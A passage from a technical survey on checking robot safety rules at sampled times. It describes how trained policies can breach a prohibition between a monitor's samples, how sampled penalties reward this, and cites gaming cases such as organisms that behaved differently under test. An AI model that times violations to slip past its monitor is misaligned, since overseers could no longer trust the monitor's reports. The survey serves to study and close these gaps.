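At the second sample, the tool is moving away at 2 m/s. If the policy now commands 40 m/s² towards the person, h rises to 0.08 m and returns to 0.03 m by the third sample, with the tool approaching again. Ten seconds of this motion would contain 50 dips below zero and about 3.2 s of violation. All 101 samples would read 0.53 m, so the sampled robustness would be 0.03, while the continuous-time robustness would be −0.02.

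### Policies that update faster than the monitor samples

The policy issues five commands for every sample the monitor takes. For motion along a line, the tool's position and speed at the next sample depend on only two combinations of those commands. The policy can vary the other three to change the path between samples without changing either value at the next sample. If the monitor reads only the distance, the policy can vary four combinations without changing the reading.

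A tool at rest can make an excursion and be at rest in the same place by the next sample if it receives several commands in that interval, but not if it receives only one. Slowing the policy to the monitor's rate would therefore prevent such excursions, but not the 5 cm dip, which needs only one command for the whole 100 ms. *A Zero-stealthy Attack for Sampled-data Control Systems via Input Redundancy* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2018) shows more generally that when actuators update faster than sensors sample, tampering with the commands can seriously disturb a system while its sampled outputs look normal.

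### What a sampled penalty rewards

A common way to teach a policy a prohibition is to subtract a penalty from its reward. If the penalty grows with the depth of each illegal sample, the total for an episode is

R = Σ r_k − w Σ max(0, −h(x(t_k))),

where r_k is the reward for the task at step k and w is the weight of the penalty. The path between samples doesn't appear in the penalty. If two trajectories have the same sampled states and earn the same task reward, R is equal for both, even if one dips into the forbidden region. The learning algorithm works from these totals, so it has no reason to prefer the legal trajectory. If the dip saves time or energy, the illegal trajectory scores higher.

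Many tasks also reward motion close to the boundary. Suppose the tool must get from one side of the person to the other as quickly as possible. The shortest legal path follows the 0.5 m circle for part of the way. If the penalty applies only every 100 ms, the tool can get there slightly faster by being on the circle at each sample and moving in straight lines in between. At 2 m/s, each line is 20 cm long and cuts 1 cm into the forbidden region. The acceleration limit would round off the corners, but the best path would still cut inside the circle, and a policy that learned it would have solved the stated problem correctly.

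The saving here is tiny, because a 20 cm chord is only 0.7% shorter than the arc, and randomness in training could easily hide it. If the forbidden region were a thin strip, crossing it would save the whole detour. The check rate also matters. With checks every 20 ms, as in mjlab's example, a head-on dip between legal samples is at most 2 mm deep, while a penalty from the 10 Hz monitor allows dips of up to 5 cm.

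Randomness in the policy's actions or in the timing of the checks can discourage dips during training. If the actions are random, a policy that aims for h = 0 at a sample will often end up with h below zero there, and the penalty will push it outwards. If the timing of the checks changes at random from one episode to the next, a 10 Hz sample falls within a 63 ms dip 63% of the time, so the penalty usually applies. If the checks always fall at the same point in the motion, a dip between them can go unpenalized in every episode.

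Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call this flaw a misspecification of scope, in which the reward measures the right thing over too small a part of time or space. Their example is a city that monitors traffic speed only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. They trained policies on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments. With five of the rewards, including one that measured traffic speed only near a merge, the policies did worse on the true objective as they became more capable.

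In another traffic experiment, Pan and colleagues rounded each action to a multiple of a fixed number. Finer rounding left the flawed reward about the same but lowered the true one, which supports the idea that extra freedom of control can make a flawed reward more harmful. They compare finer control to a car that corrects its course every millisecond instead of every second, but the experiment changed the precision of the actions, not their frequency.

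### Accident, selection and deliberate choice

A dip that the monitor misses may be accidental, as when a hold or a vibration carries the tool past the limit between samples. If the cause is unrelated to the sampling clock, some of the dips will coincide with samples over many runs, and the monitor will report them.

Training can also select for dips that fall between samples, because the penalty removes those that coincide with a sample. The network only needs to have learned a motion that scored well, and this requires no internal representation of the monitor. If someone later changed the sampling times, the policy would continue to dip at the old times and the monitor would detect it.

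To place a dip between samples deliberately, a policy would have to represent the monitor, predict when it will sample and time the dip accordingly. If the policy then learned of a new sampling schedule, it would change when it dips. The small networks in *Agentic Robot Creation* receive no input about a monitor. A policy with access to the monitor's code or settings would have more information for predicting the samples, but access alone would not show that it was using that information.

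*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes an example of selection without deliberation. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent did. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

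The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. The organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some fast copiers still passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates continuously along each line of descent. The organisms' behaviour had come to depend on when the test took place, although they were far too simple to have a plan.

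### Exploits of time steps and physics engines

The closest documented parallel to a violation between samples also comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Nick Cheney and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design soft robots in a simulator that used smaller time steps for robots with more cells, which it treated as less stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a large time step. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between two steps before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator pushed the cells out with a corrective force, and the added energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

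"No part of the robot may be below the ground" is a prohibition, and the simulator checked it once per time step. Selection favoured bodies that made the gaps between checks longer. The researchers increased the damping on ground contact, raised the minimum robot size and adjusted how the time step was calculated. However, the robots gained from the simulator's reaction to the breach, whereas a dip that the monitor misses produces no reaction.

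Karl Sims ran into a related problem in the 1990s, when he evolved virtual creatures that swam. His simulator used the Euler method, which treats the rates of change as constant during each time step. This worked for ordinary motion, but errors built up when creatures moved quickly. Some evolved to twitch small body parts, which gave them enough false energy to shoot through the water. In the jumping experiments, creatures threw themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a collision error. After Sims patched both faults, the creatures evolved realistic ways of moving.

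An evaluation of real hardware can also miss behavior at times it doesn't measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who tried to evolve a circuit that would oscillate steadily at 25 kHz without the capacitors that normally set the frequency. One circuit had a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The scoring program measured the output over only 2 ms, and some of these signals were stable for that long.

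Reinforcement learning agents have exploited physics engines in similar ways. Dharna and colleagues retell a hide-and-seek experiment in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which the hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves without touching the ground. Earlier, the hiders had carried a wall away across an endless plain, until the researchers enclosed the area and penalised agents for leaving it. The researchers attributed the ramp trick to MuJoCo's contact physics but did not trace it to the time step.

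Pan and colleagues trained agents on the Atari game Riverraid with a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug in how the game simulated time. It froze their plane at the start of the level while the simulation continued, so they collected the reward without flying.

According to *Factory* (2022), a paper on simulating robotic assembly, developers commonly find that reinforcement learning agents exploit any inaccuracy or instability that raises their reward. *IndustReal* (2023) measured the effect of correcting for one such inaccuracy in a peg-insertion task, where the simulator sometimes let the two parts overlap. The researchers discarded the return from any episode with an overlap of more than 1 mm and reduced the other returns by a factor that depended on the overlap. Policies trained this way succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of simulated trials,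 depending on how much overlap the evaluation allowed.

In *IndustReal*, policies trained without the correction, or with only half of it, succeeded at most 40% of the time, even when the evaluation counted successes with any amount of overlap. The overlap comes from an error in the contact model rather than a gap between checks, but the remedy is still relevant because the training signal included the depth of the violation as well as task success.

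*Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained in a simulator for a one-tenth-scale car. Earlier learned policies had swerved rapidly from side to side on real cars. The paper attributes this to simulators that let the steering go from full lock on one side to full lock on the other between consecutive time steps. A real steering motor needs time to turn the wheels, and such a reversal would destabilise the car.

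The reward fell by 2 whenever two consecutive steering commands were at opposite extremes, and a step at full throttle earned 5. Trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, the policy stopped making these reversals within the first 50,000 of its 20 million training steps. The finished policy drove the real car smoothly round a 90° corner at 1, 3 and 5 m/s, although at 5 m/s it ran wide because the tyres had reached their grip limit.

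All three rewards that Sivashangaran and colleagues compared included the penalty, so the study does not isolate its effect. As printed, the penalty also applies only to exact full-lock reversals, so a swing that stopped slightly short would not be penalized. The researchers argue that reversals didn't improve lap times in simulation and persisted because they were not penalized. If they are right, a policy can settle on a harmful transient that training never rewarded, because nothing discouraged it. A penalty computed only at the samples also doesn't discourage dips between them.

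### The missing test

None of these experiments shows a policy that learned to violate an STL prohibition between a monitor's samples. A limited search found no study that trained a policy with safe reinforcement learning, which imposes constraints as well as rewards, and then re-evaluated it at a finer time step. It also found no direct test of a trained policy against an STL monitor for violations between samples. The evolved robots show that an optimiser can exploit a gap between time steps, and the racing study shows how a training signal can miss a fast reversal. Neither shows how often a policy trained with a sampled penalty would breach the prohibition, or by how much.

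The simulator already computes much of the data for such a test. In mjlab's 50 Hz example, a researcher could record h at all ten physics steps of each update and compare the lowest value across all steps with the lowest value at the updates alone. This check would still be sampled, but every 2 ms instead of every 20 ms.

To test whether training selected for violations between samples or they arose by chance, the researcher could train a second group of policies with penalties at every physics step and compare the two groups. The researcher could also shift the monitor's sampling times, which would expose a motion that training had fitted to the original times. If the monitor sampled the rippling tool 50 ms later, h would alternate between −0.02 and 0.08 m instead of staying at 0.03 m, and the monitor would report a violation at the first negative value.

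## When a margin at the samples guarantees satisfaction in continuous time

Finer or shifted sampling can expose a particular violation, but it cannot prove that there are none, because a shorter violation could still fit between the new samples. A proof needs a limit on how far the signal can move between samples. If the tool is 0.75 m from the person at one sample and can move at most 0.2 m before the next, it cannot come within 0.5 m in between, whatever the policy does.

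Fainekos and Pappas extended this argument from single predicates to whole formulas, including nested ones, in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (2007). Their *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009) restates the result and adds a theorem that can certify violations as well as satisfaction.

Both papers use metric temporal logic with propositions that stand for regions of the state space. The robustness of a proposition is the distance from the current state to the boundary of its region, positive inside the region and negative outside. The tool's region is everywhere at least 0.5 m from the person, so this distance equals h, and the theorems apply directly to the prohibition.

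### A formula with stricter timing

The theorem assumes a motion bound E, a nondecreasing function such that the states x(t) and x(t′) at any two times t and t′ are at most E(|t − t′|) apart. Δ is the longest gap between samples, so the samples may be unevenly spaced. For a signal with Lipschitz constant L, E(Δ) = LΔ, so the tool's speed limit gives E(0.1 s) = 0.2 m. Over the Wi-Fi link that Mahmood and colleagues timed, with gaps of up to 127 ms, E(Δ) would be 0.254 m.

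A margin in h does not correct the timing errors that sampling causes in windows and nested formulas. Fainekos and Pappas therefore check a stricter formula, using an idea from Huang, Voeten and Geilen. They move every "not" inwards to the predicates, then adjust each time interval by Δ at both ends.

| Operator | Original interval | Strengthened interval |
|---|---|---|
| "eventually" and "until" | [a, b] | [a + Δ, b − Δ] |
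| "always" | [a, b] | [a − Δ, b + Δ] |

Moving a "not" past an "until" produces another operator, "release". The formula "φ releases ψ" requires ψ to hold throughout the interval, but lifts this requirement once φ has been true. "Always ψ" is the special case in which φ is never true, so the intervals of "release" grow in the same way as those of "always".

Narrowing the F interval and widening the G interval both make the formula harder to satisfy. The response part of Maler and Ničković's circuit rule is F[0, 600] G[0, 300], applied to "the signal is below 1". With samples every 50 units, the strengthened version is F[50, 550] G[−50, 350]. The monitor must find a sample 50 to 550 units after the trigger with the signal below 1 from 50 units before that sample until 350 units after it.

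### Enough samples and a long enough recording

The sampling step Δ must be less than a third of the shortest interval in the formula. Shrinking an interval from a to b removes 2Δ from its length, and the remainder must be longer than Δ to guarantee that it contains a sample. This requires b − a − 2Δ > Δ, or Δ < (b − a)/3. The shortest interval in the response part of the circuit rule is 300 units, so the step must be below 100.

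The one-third condition is a simple rule that is safe for all operators. The underlying assumption is that Δ is shorter than every interval in both the original and the strengthened formula. Strengthening lengthens an "always" interval, so if a formula has no other temporal operator, Δ only needs to be shorter than the original intervals. The tool's interval is 10 s, so a step of 0.1 s easily meets either condition.

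A requirement such as "eventually, exactly 5 seconds from now" has an interval of length zero, so no positive sampling step can be shorter than the interval. Shrinking the interval would leave it empty, and there may be no sample at that instant. The theorem therefore applies to metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which is metric temporal logic without single-instant intervals.

The recording must also be longer than the temporal depth of the strengthened formula and end less than Δ after the last sample. Fainekos and Pappas show why with a signal that lasts 2.4 time units and is sampled every 0.5, with the last sample at 2.0. The formula requires p throughout [2.2, 4.2]. The step is less than a third of the interval's length, and the recording ends only 0.4 after the last sample. However, no sample falls in the interval, so the sampled formula is vacuously true even though p might be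 false between 2.2 and 2.4.

Nesting adds to a formula's depth. In one of their examples, an outer "until" has the interval [4, 6], and the deepest formula inside it depends on the signal up to 4 units further ahead, so the depth is 6 + 4 = 10. The tool's strengthened formula is G[−0.1 s, 10.1 s] (h ≥ 0), so its recording has to run past 10.1 s. The start at −0.1 s makes no difference because there are no samples before time zero.

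### The theorem and its proof

The theorem states that if the sampled robustness of the strengthened formula exceeds E(Δ) at sample k, the original formula is true in continuous time at every instant of the recording within Δ of t_k. If the robustness exceeds E(Δ) at the first sample, the trajectory satisfies the formula in both readings.

The proof is by induction, starting with predicates. If the robustness of a predicate is greater than E(Δ) at sample k, the state is inside the region and more than E(Δ) from its boundary. The state can move at most E(Δ) in time Δ, so it cannot be at the boundary at any time within Δ before or after t_k. The same argument works for a negated predicate, with the state outside the region.

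The robustness of "φ and ψ" is the smaller of the robustness values of φ and ψ. If it is greater than E(Δ), both values are, so φ and ψ are both true throughout the stretch around t_k. The robustness of "φ or ψ" is the larger of the two values, so if it is greater than E(Δ), at least one of φ and ψ is true throughout the stretch.

For "φ until ψ", the sampled robustness exceeds E(Δ) only if ψ passes the test at some sample j in the shrunken window and φ passes it at every sample from k to j − 1. Let t be any instant within Δ of t_k. Its window, from t + a to t + b, is shifted by at most Δ from the window of t_k, so it still contains t_j, because the shrunken window is shorter by Δ at each end.

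By induction, ψ is true at t_j, and φ is true within Δ of every sample from k to j − 1. Neighbouring samples are at most Δ apart, so these intervals cover all the time from t to t_j. Therefore "φ until ψ" is true at t. "Eventually ψ" is the case in which φ is always true.

For "always ψ", ψ passes the test at every sample in the grown window. The stretches around those samples cover the whole window, including its ends. For any t within Δ of t_k, the original window from t + a to t + b lies inside the grown one, so ψ is true throughout the original window. "Release" also allows the case where φ has already passed the test at an earlier sample.

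The theorem's conclusion has to cover an interval of time because formulas can be nested. In the earlier lamp example, the inner formula was true at two neighbouring samples but false between them. The theorem rules out such errors because an inner formula that passes at a sample is also true for a time Δ on either side of it.

The theorem could not certify anything about the lamp itself, because the lamp's h jumps between −1 and 1. E(Δ) is therefore at least 2 for any step, while the robustness is never more than 1. Fainekos and Pappas list an extension to true-or-false signals as important future work.

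### Three worked examples

Fainekos and Pappas apply the theorem to three signals. In each case the sampled robustness of the strengthened formula is greater than E(Δ), so the continuous signal satisfies the requirement.

| Signal | Requirement | Δ | E(Δ) | Sampled robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin t + sin 2t | until time 9π/2, whenever the signal is 1.5 or more, it is −1 or less at some time between π and 2π later | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7428 |
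| sin t + sin 2t, plus noise of up to 0.1 | the signal stays between −4 and 4 until time 4π, and is 0 or less at some time between 3π and 4π | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.7372 |
| output of a feedback system with a limited input | at some time between 6 and 8 s, the output is within 0.25 of zero and stays there for the next 10 s | 0.045 s | 0.2182 | 0.2372 |

The derivative of sin t + sin 2t is cos t + 2 cos 2t, which is never more than 3 in absolute value, so L = 3 and E(0.2) = 0.6. The robustness of 0.7428 comes from the sample at time 18.0, where the signal is −1.7428. The signal never falls below about −1.760, so the robustness cannot be more than about 0.760 at any sampling rate. A step longer than about 0.253 would therefore always fail the test.

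With noise, two values of the signal can differ by an additional 0.2, so E(t) = 3t + 0.2. The step is two and a half times as long as in the first example, but the requirement is much looser, so the signal still passes. Even with faster sampling, the margin needed at the samples could not fall below 0.2.

Roop and colleagues call this approach principled but say it makes strong assumptions about the signal's smoothness. The noisy example weakens this objection, because the noise can jump by up to 0.2 at any moment. The theorem requires a limit on how far the signal moves between samples, but the movement need not be smooth. The theorem can therefore handle a moving tool with a known top speed, which Roop and colleagues' own hypothesis cannot.

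The feedback system has two state variables and a control input that saturates at ±1. Fainekos and Pappas show that its state stays inside an ellipse, which limits its speed and gives an L of about 4.85 for the output. The allowed band extends 0.25 on each side of zero, so the robustness cannot exceed 0.25. Even an output of exactly zero would fail the test if the time between samples were longer than about 0.052 s. The simulation that produced the trajectory used integration steps of at most 1 ms. Fainekos and Pappas treat the simulation as exact, so the guarantee does not cover any error in it.

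### When the test fails

If the sampled robustness is E(Δ) or less, the theorem doesn't establish whether the rule holds between samples. The rippling tool from the previous section is 0.53 m from the person at every sample but breaks the rule between them. A tool that stays still at 0.53 m produces the same samples and never breaks the rule. Both fail the test because their sampled robustness is 0.03 m, below the required 0.2 m.

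Fainekos and Pappas suggest sampling more often, or adjusting the step while the monitor runs. Neither always works, because the recursive definition of robustness can understate how much disturbance a signal tolerates. Their example is a constant signal of 0 and the formula "always, the signal is 0 or more, or it is 0 or less". Every signal satisfies this formula, but both predicates have a robustness of 0 here, so the whole formula does too, and its robustness would not exceed E(Δ) at any sampling step.

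In a milder example, the signal is again 0, and it must always be between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. It could move by almost 2 in either direction without breaking the rule, but its robustness is only 1. Fainekos and Pappas prove that when a signal satisfies a formula built only from predicates, negated predicates, "and" and "always", the robustness is exactly the distance to the nearest violating signals. The prohibition on the tool is one of these formulas.

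Furia and Rossi found a similar limitation in their method for verifying flat formulas by sampling. In their example, p becomes true at some point and then stays true, and the property to verify is that whenever p is true, it is also true "eventually, exactly one time unit later". The system has this property, but their algorithm is inconclusive for every sampling period. When it converts the property to discrete time, the single-instant interval becomes empty, and the property becomes "p is never true".

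"Always, exactly one time unit later" means the same as "eventually, exactly one time unit later", because the interval contains only one instant. However, the discrete version of the "always" formula widens the interval by one sampling period on each side, so it also requires p to be true at the samples just before and just after that instant. p meets this requirement if it stays true. Whether a sampled test can prove a property can therefore depend on which of two equivalent formulas is used to express it.

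### Bounds in both directions

The theorem that Fainekos and Pappas added in 2009 gives a range for the continuous-time robustness ρ in terms of the sampled robustness ρ_s:

ρ_s − E(Δ) ≤ ρ ≤ ρ_s + E(Δ).

The trajectory satisfies the formula if ρ_s is greater than E(Δ) and violates it if ρ_s is less than −E(Δ). Between these values, the test is inconclusive. As before, the range applies at every instant within Δ of the sample.

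This theorem leaves the formula's time intervals unchanged but places stricter conditions on the sampling. All intervals must be closed, with rational endpoints, and the sampling step must be constant and divide every finite endpoint exactly. For the feedback system, whose formula has interval endpoints at 0, 6, 8 and 10 s, a step of 0.01 s works but 0.045 s does not. Single-instant intervals are now allowed, because a sample always falls on that instant.

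The sampled version of "φ until ψ" must also require φ at the sample where ψ holds. In the continuous version, the time used for ψ may fall slightly after that sample, within Δ of it, and φ has to hold until then. Without the extra requirement, the last sample where φ is required would come one step too early, leaving part of that time uncovered.

If the recording is finite, either all the intervals must be bounded and the recording must be longer than the formula's temporal depth plus Δ, or every interval must start at 0. Formulas without time limits meet the second condition, since their intervals run from 0 to infinity. These conditions don't specify how to choose the step, but a shorter step generally gives a narrower range.

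The proof follows the same pattern as before. If the state moves by at most E(Δ), a predicate's robustness changes by at most E(Δ). This holds even if the state crosses the predicate's boundary, because it then travels at least the sum of its distances from the boundary before and after. Changing each input of a minimum or maximum by at most E(Δ) changes the result by at most E(Δ), so the same bound holds for the whole formula. The sampling conditions ensure that every instant in a continuous window is within Δ of a sample in the sampled window, and vice versa.

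With a constant step of 0.01 s, the feedback system had a sampled robustness of about 0.2379, and E(Δ) was about 0.0485. Its continuous-time robustness is therefore between 0.1894 and 0.2864. The upper limit is uninformative because the robustness cannot exceed 0.25. The lower limit means that any output within 0.189 of this one at every instant also satisfies the requirement.

For a plain prohibition, a single sample with h below zero proves a violation without any margin. The range is more helpful for "eventually". Suppose the tool must also come within 0.2 m of a rest position at some time during the 10 seconds, and the closest sample is 0.45 m away. The sampled robustness is −0.25 m and E(Δ) is 0.2 m, so the tool cannot have come within 0.2 m of the rest position between samples.

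### Half the margin for a plain prohibition

The 2007 theorem requires the tool's sampled robustness to be greater than 0.2 m. Every sample must therefore be more than 0.7 m from the person, and the recording must run past 10.1 s.

The two-sided theorem applies to the original 101 samples because 0.1 s divides 10 s exactly and the interval starts at 0. For the breach at 3.0 s, the sampled robustness was 0.02 m, so the continuous-time robustness is between −0.18 and 0.22 m. For "always", the continuous-time value cannot exceed the sampled one, which narrows the range to −0.18 to 0.02 m. The true value is −0.03 m.

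A direct argument shows that a plain "always" needs only half the margin. If there are samples at both ends of the interval, every instant t lies between two samples that are at most Δ apart. The nearer one, at t_k, is at most Δ/2 away. Since h is the distance to a boundary, it can change by at most E(Δ/2) in that time:

h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(t_k)) − E(Δ/2).

If h is at least E(Δ/2) at every sample, it is never negative between samples. For the tool, E(0.05 s) is 0.1 m, so it is enough for the tool to be at least 0.6 m from the person at every sample. This argument doesn't require a longer recording, a constant step or a strengthened formula.

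The first and last samples matter because any time before the first or after the last has a sample on only one side. If the last sample came at 9.92 s, the tool could move up to 0.16 m in the remaining 0.08 s, so the last sample would need a margin of 0.16 m.

The general proof needs the full step in the "until" case. There, φ does not have to pass at sample j, where ψ passes, so sample j − 1 alone has to cover the gap between the two samples. In a plain "always", the predicate has to pass at both neighbouring samples, so each can cover half of the gap.

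If we knew only the speed limit, no smaller margin would be safe. A tool 0.6 m away could approach at 2 m/s for 50 ms, reach exactly 0.5 m, reverse instantly and be back at 0.6 m for the next sample. If the tool were any closer at the two samples, the same motion would break the rule. The tool's acceleration limit prevents an instant reversal, so a motion bound that accounts for this limit can be tighter.

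### Why robustness inherits the predicates' Lipschitz constants

So far, h has been a distance, which changes by no more than the state moves. Other predicate functions can change faster or slower. If h has Lipschitz constant L_h with respect to the state, meaning that |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L_h‖x − y‖ for all states x and y, the margin for a plain prohibition becomes L_h E(Δ/2).

The same idea extends to whole formulas. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, prove that if every predicate function is Lipschitz continuous, so is the robustness. They use this to calculate how large a disturbance a system can tolerate before it breaks an STL formula. The result depends on a property of the minimum:

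|min(a, b) − min(c, d)| ≤ max(|a − c|, |b − d|).

At each step of the robustness calculation, the output changes by no more than the largest change among the inputs. For example, the minimum of 3 and 5 is 3, and if each number changes by at most 1, the minimum stays between 2 and 4. The maximum has the same property, and "not" only changes the sign. The Lipschitz constant of the whole formula is therefore at most the largest constant among its predicates, however long the formula is.

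A continuous-time interval contains infinitely many instants, so the calculation also needs a version of the inequality for infinitely many numbers. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) states one for the infimum and supremum, which generalise the minimum and maximum to infinite sets. If two functions differ by at most ε everywhere, their infima differ by at most ε, and so do their suprema.

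The distance between two signals has to be the largest gap between them at any time. *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures* (Akella, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) defines it with a minimum over time, but this appears to be a misprint because the proof needs a maximum. With a minimum, two trajectories that coincided at one moment would have a distance of zero, even if one later came much closer to the person than the other.

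They use the result to build a controller that keeps a robot close to a trajectory known to satisfy the formula. The permitted deviation is the trajectory's robustness divided by the Lipschitz constant. To show that every predicate has a suitable function, they choose h to be minus the distance to the permitted region. This function is zero inside the region, so it cannot provide a positive margin. The signed distance that Fainekos and Pappas use is positive inside the region and also has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in ordinary space.

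A monitor can also replace the real trajectory with a step signal that always takes the value of the nearest sample. If the samples span the time that the formula covers, the step signal is never more than E(Δ/2) from the real trajectory. The formula's continuous-time robustness on the two signals therefore differs by at most L E(Δ/2), where L is now the largest Lipschitz constant among the predicates.

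This works for nested formulas and intervals of any length, but the monitor must evaluate the step signal in continuous time, including at the moments halfway between samples when its value changes. For a plain "always", this gives the same half-step margin as before.

*Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) uses the nearest sample to each point in a proof about controller design. In one example, a mobile robot must reach a target within 6 seconds and avoid an obstacle throughout. The method designs a moving tube for the robot to stay inside by solving an optimisation problem at finitely many sampled points. It accepts the result for all of continuous time only if η* + Lε < 0, where η* is the optimal value of the sampled problem, L is a Lipschitz constant and ε is the greatest distance from any point to its nearest sample. A sufficiently negative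 η* plays the same role as a positive margin in h.

The size of the margin depends on how the designer writes the predicate. The rule for the tool could use the squared distance, with h = d² − 0.25, where d is the distance in metres. This h has the same sign as d − 0.5 at every distance, but it changes faster when the tool is far away. If the tool can be up to 3 m from the person, L_h is 6 and the margin is 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 m². Every sample must then have d² ≥ 0.85, or d of at least 0.92 m, compared with 0.6 m when the predicate uses the plain distance.

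## How far a trajectory can move between samples

The margins in the last section are reliable only if the motion bound used to compute them is correct. The tool's bound came from a stated top speed of 2 m/s. On a real machine, someone has to derive or measure the top speed, and if the value is too low, a monitor can certify a trajectory that breaks the rule.

### A speed limit from the limits on the inputs

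Control engineers usually describe a system by an equation ẋ = f(x, u), which gives the rate of change of the state x under the input u. If f is continuous and the permitted states X and permitted inputs U are closed, bounded sets, the rate of change has a largest size:

M = max |f(x, u)| over all x in X and all u in U.

*Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) uses this number to connect sampled and continuous-time control. It proves that shrinking the regions in a formula by (M + δ)τ/2 is enough to cover the motion between samples, where τ is the sampling period and δ is the largest disturbance to the rate of change. This margin is the half-step E(Δ/2) from the last section, with M + δ as the Lipschitz constant.

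M does not depend on the policy, because the maximum is taken over every input in U. Even a neural network whose output jumps from full speed forwards to full speed backwards after a tiny change in its observation cannot move the state faster than M. The bound still holds after the policy is retrained.

The speed limit depends on something beneath the policy, such as the motor drive, to keep the inputs inside U by clipping commands that are too large. The state also has to stay in X, because f may be larger elsewhere, and the paper treats this as one more safety requirement. It can be checked from the samples. If the state is inside X and more than (M + δ)Δ from its edge at one sample, it cannot leave X before the next, because the speed limit applies until it leaves.

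Applying the formula to the tool's full state gives a margin of 2 m, which is much larger than necessary. The state includes velocity, which can change at 40 m/s², so M is about 40. The prohibition concerns only the distance, so it is enough to use the greatest rate at which h can change. This rate is the maximum of |∇h(x) · f(x, u)|, where ∇h is the gradient of h. For the tool it is 2 m/s, which gives a half-step margin of 0.1 m. If the person could also walk towards the tool at 1.5 m/s, the rate would be 3.5 m/s and the margin would be 0.175 m.

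### When the policy's own Lipschitz constant matters

A network's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change per unit of change in its observation. It is different from the L in E(Δ) = LΔ, which is a rate over time. For example, the tool's top speed is 2 m/s both under a policy that always commands full speed, which has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and under one that switches abruptly between forwards and backwards, which has no finite constant.

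If nothing clips the commands, the policy's Lipschitz constant matters because M has to account for every output the network could produce. If the network's output is known at one observation and every other observation is within r of it, every output is within r times the Lipschitz constant of the known output.

A Lipschitz bound can also let one test rule out many control sequences. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Tunable Reactive Synthesis for Lipschitz-Bounded Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, search for control sequences that satisfy an STL formula whatever the environment does. A simple search discards one sequence per counterexample, so it may never finish if there are infinitely many sequences. They illustrate this with a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player picks a real number between 0 and 3. If the robustness is Lipschitz in the controls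 with constant K, and a sequence fails with robustness −r, then every sequence closer than r/K to it fails against the same counterexample, and the search can discard them all.

When a policy chooses the controls, extending a test from one starting state to its neighbours also requires a constant for the policy, because a small difference in the state changes every later command. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues work with discrete steps, so their method does not cover the motion between steps.

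### Constants estimated from recordings

Without a reliable data sheet, an engineer may try to estimate a Lipschitz constant from data. The usual estimate is the steepest slope between any two recorded points:

L̂ = max |y_j − y_k| / |s_j − s_k|,

where y_j is the value measured at the point s_j. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects this for noise by subtracting twice the largest error in the values from the numerator and adding twice the largest error in the points to the denominator. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) uses the plain version to compare two families of controllers. An underestimate there could distort the comparison but would not bring a tool too close to anyone.

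The estimate can make a safety margin too small. No slope between exact measurements can exceed the true constant, so the steepest one is either correct or too low. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states more generally that data can give a lower confidence bound on the constant, but not an upper bound, unless they include every point.

More data help only to a limited extent. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation* cites a sample size of (1/ε) ln(1/δ), where ε is the largest fraction of new samples that may break the fitted limit and δ is now the chance that the guarantee fails. With 461 samples, an engineer can be 99% confident that at most 1% of new samples from the same distribution will break the limit, but a breach between samples could easily belong to that 1%.

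*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) tries to extrapolate beyond the steepest slope in the data. It draws many batches of random pairs, records the steepest slope in each batch, and fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. Its estimate of the true maximum slope is the upper end of that distribution plus an allowance for error. The user chooses the probability that the estimate exceeds the true value, and a higher probability makes the robot's plans more cautious. The method assumes independent samples from the whole domain.

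The number of samples needed can also be very large. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses a worst case in which the function reaches its steepest slope at a single point. It bounds the probability of failure by 3 exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)), where n is the number of samples, d is the dimension, κ is a constant that depends on d, and δ is the tolerated error. Under this bound, halving the error takes twice as many samples in one dimension but 2,048 times as many in six. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) rounds its estimate of the steepest slope up to the next value on a fixed grid. It proves that the rounded value becomes a valid bound after finitely many random evaluations, but there is no way to tell from the data when this has happened.

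Collecting data to estimate the constant may itself be dangerous. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) rules out such estimates for hard safety constraints because every query used to collect the data would have to be safe, and the engineer needs the constant to know which queries are safe.

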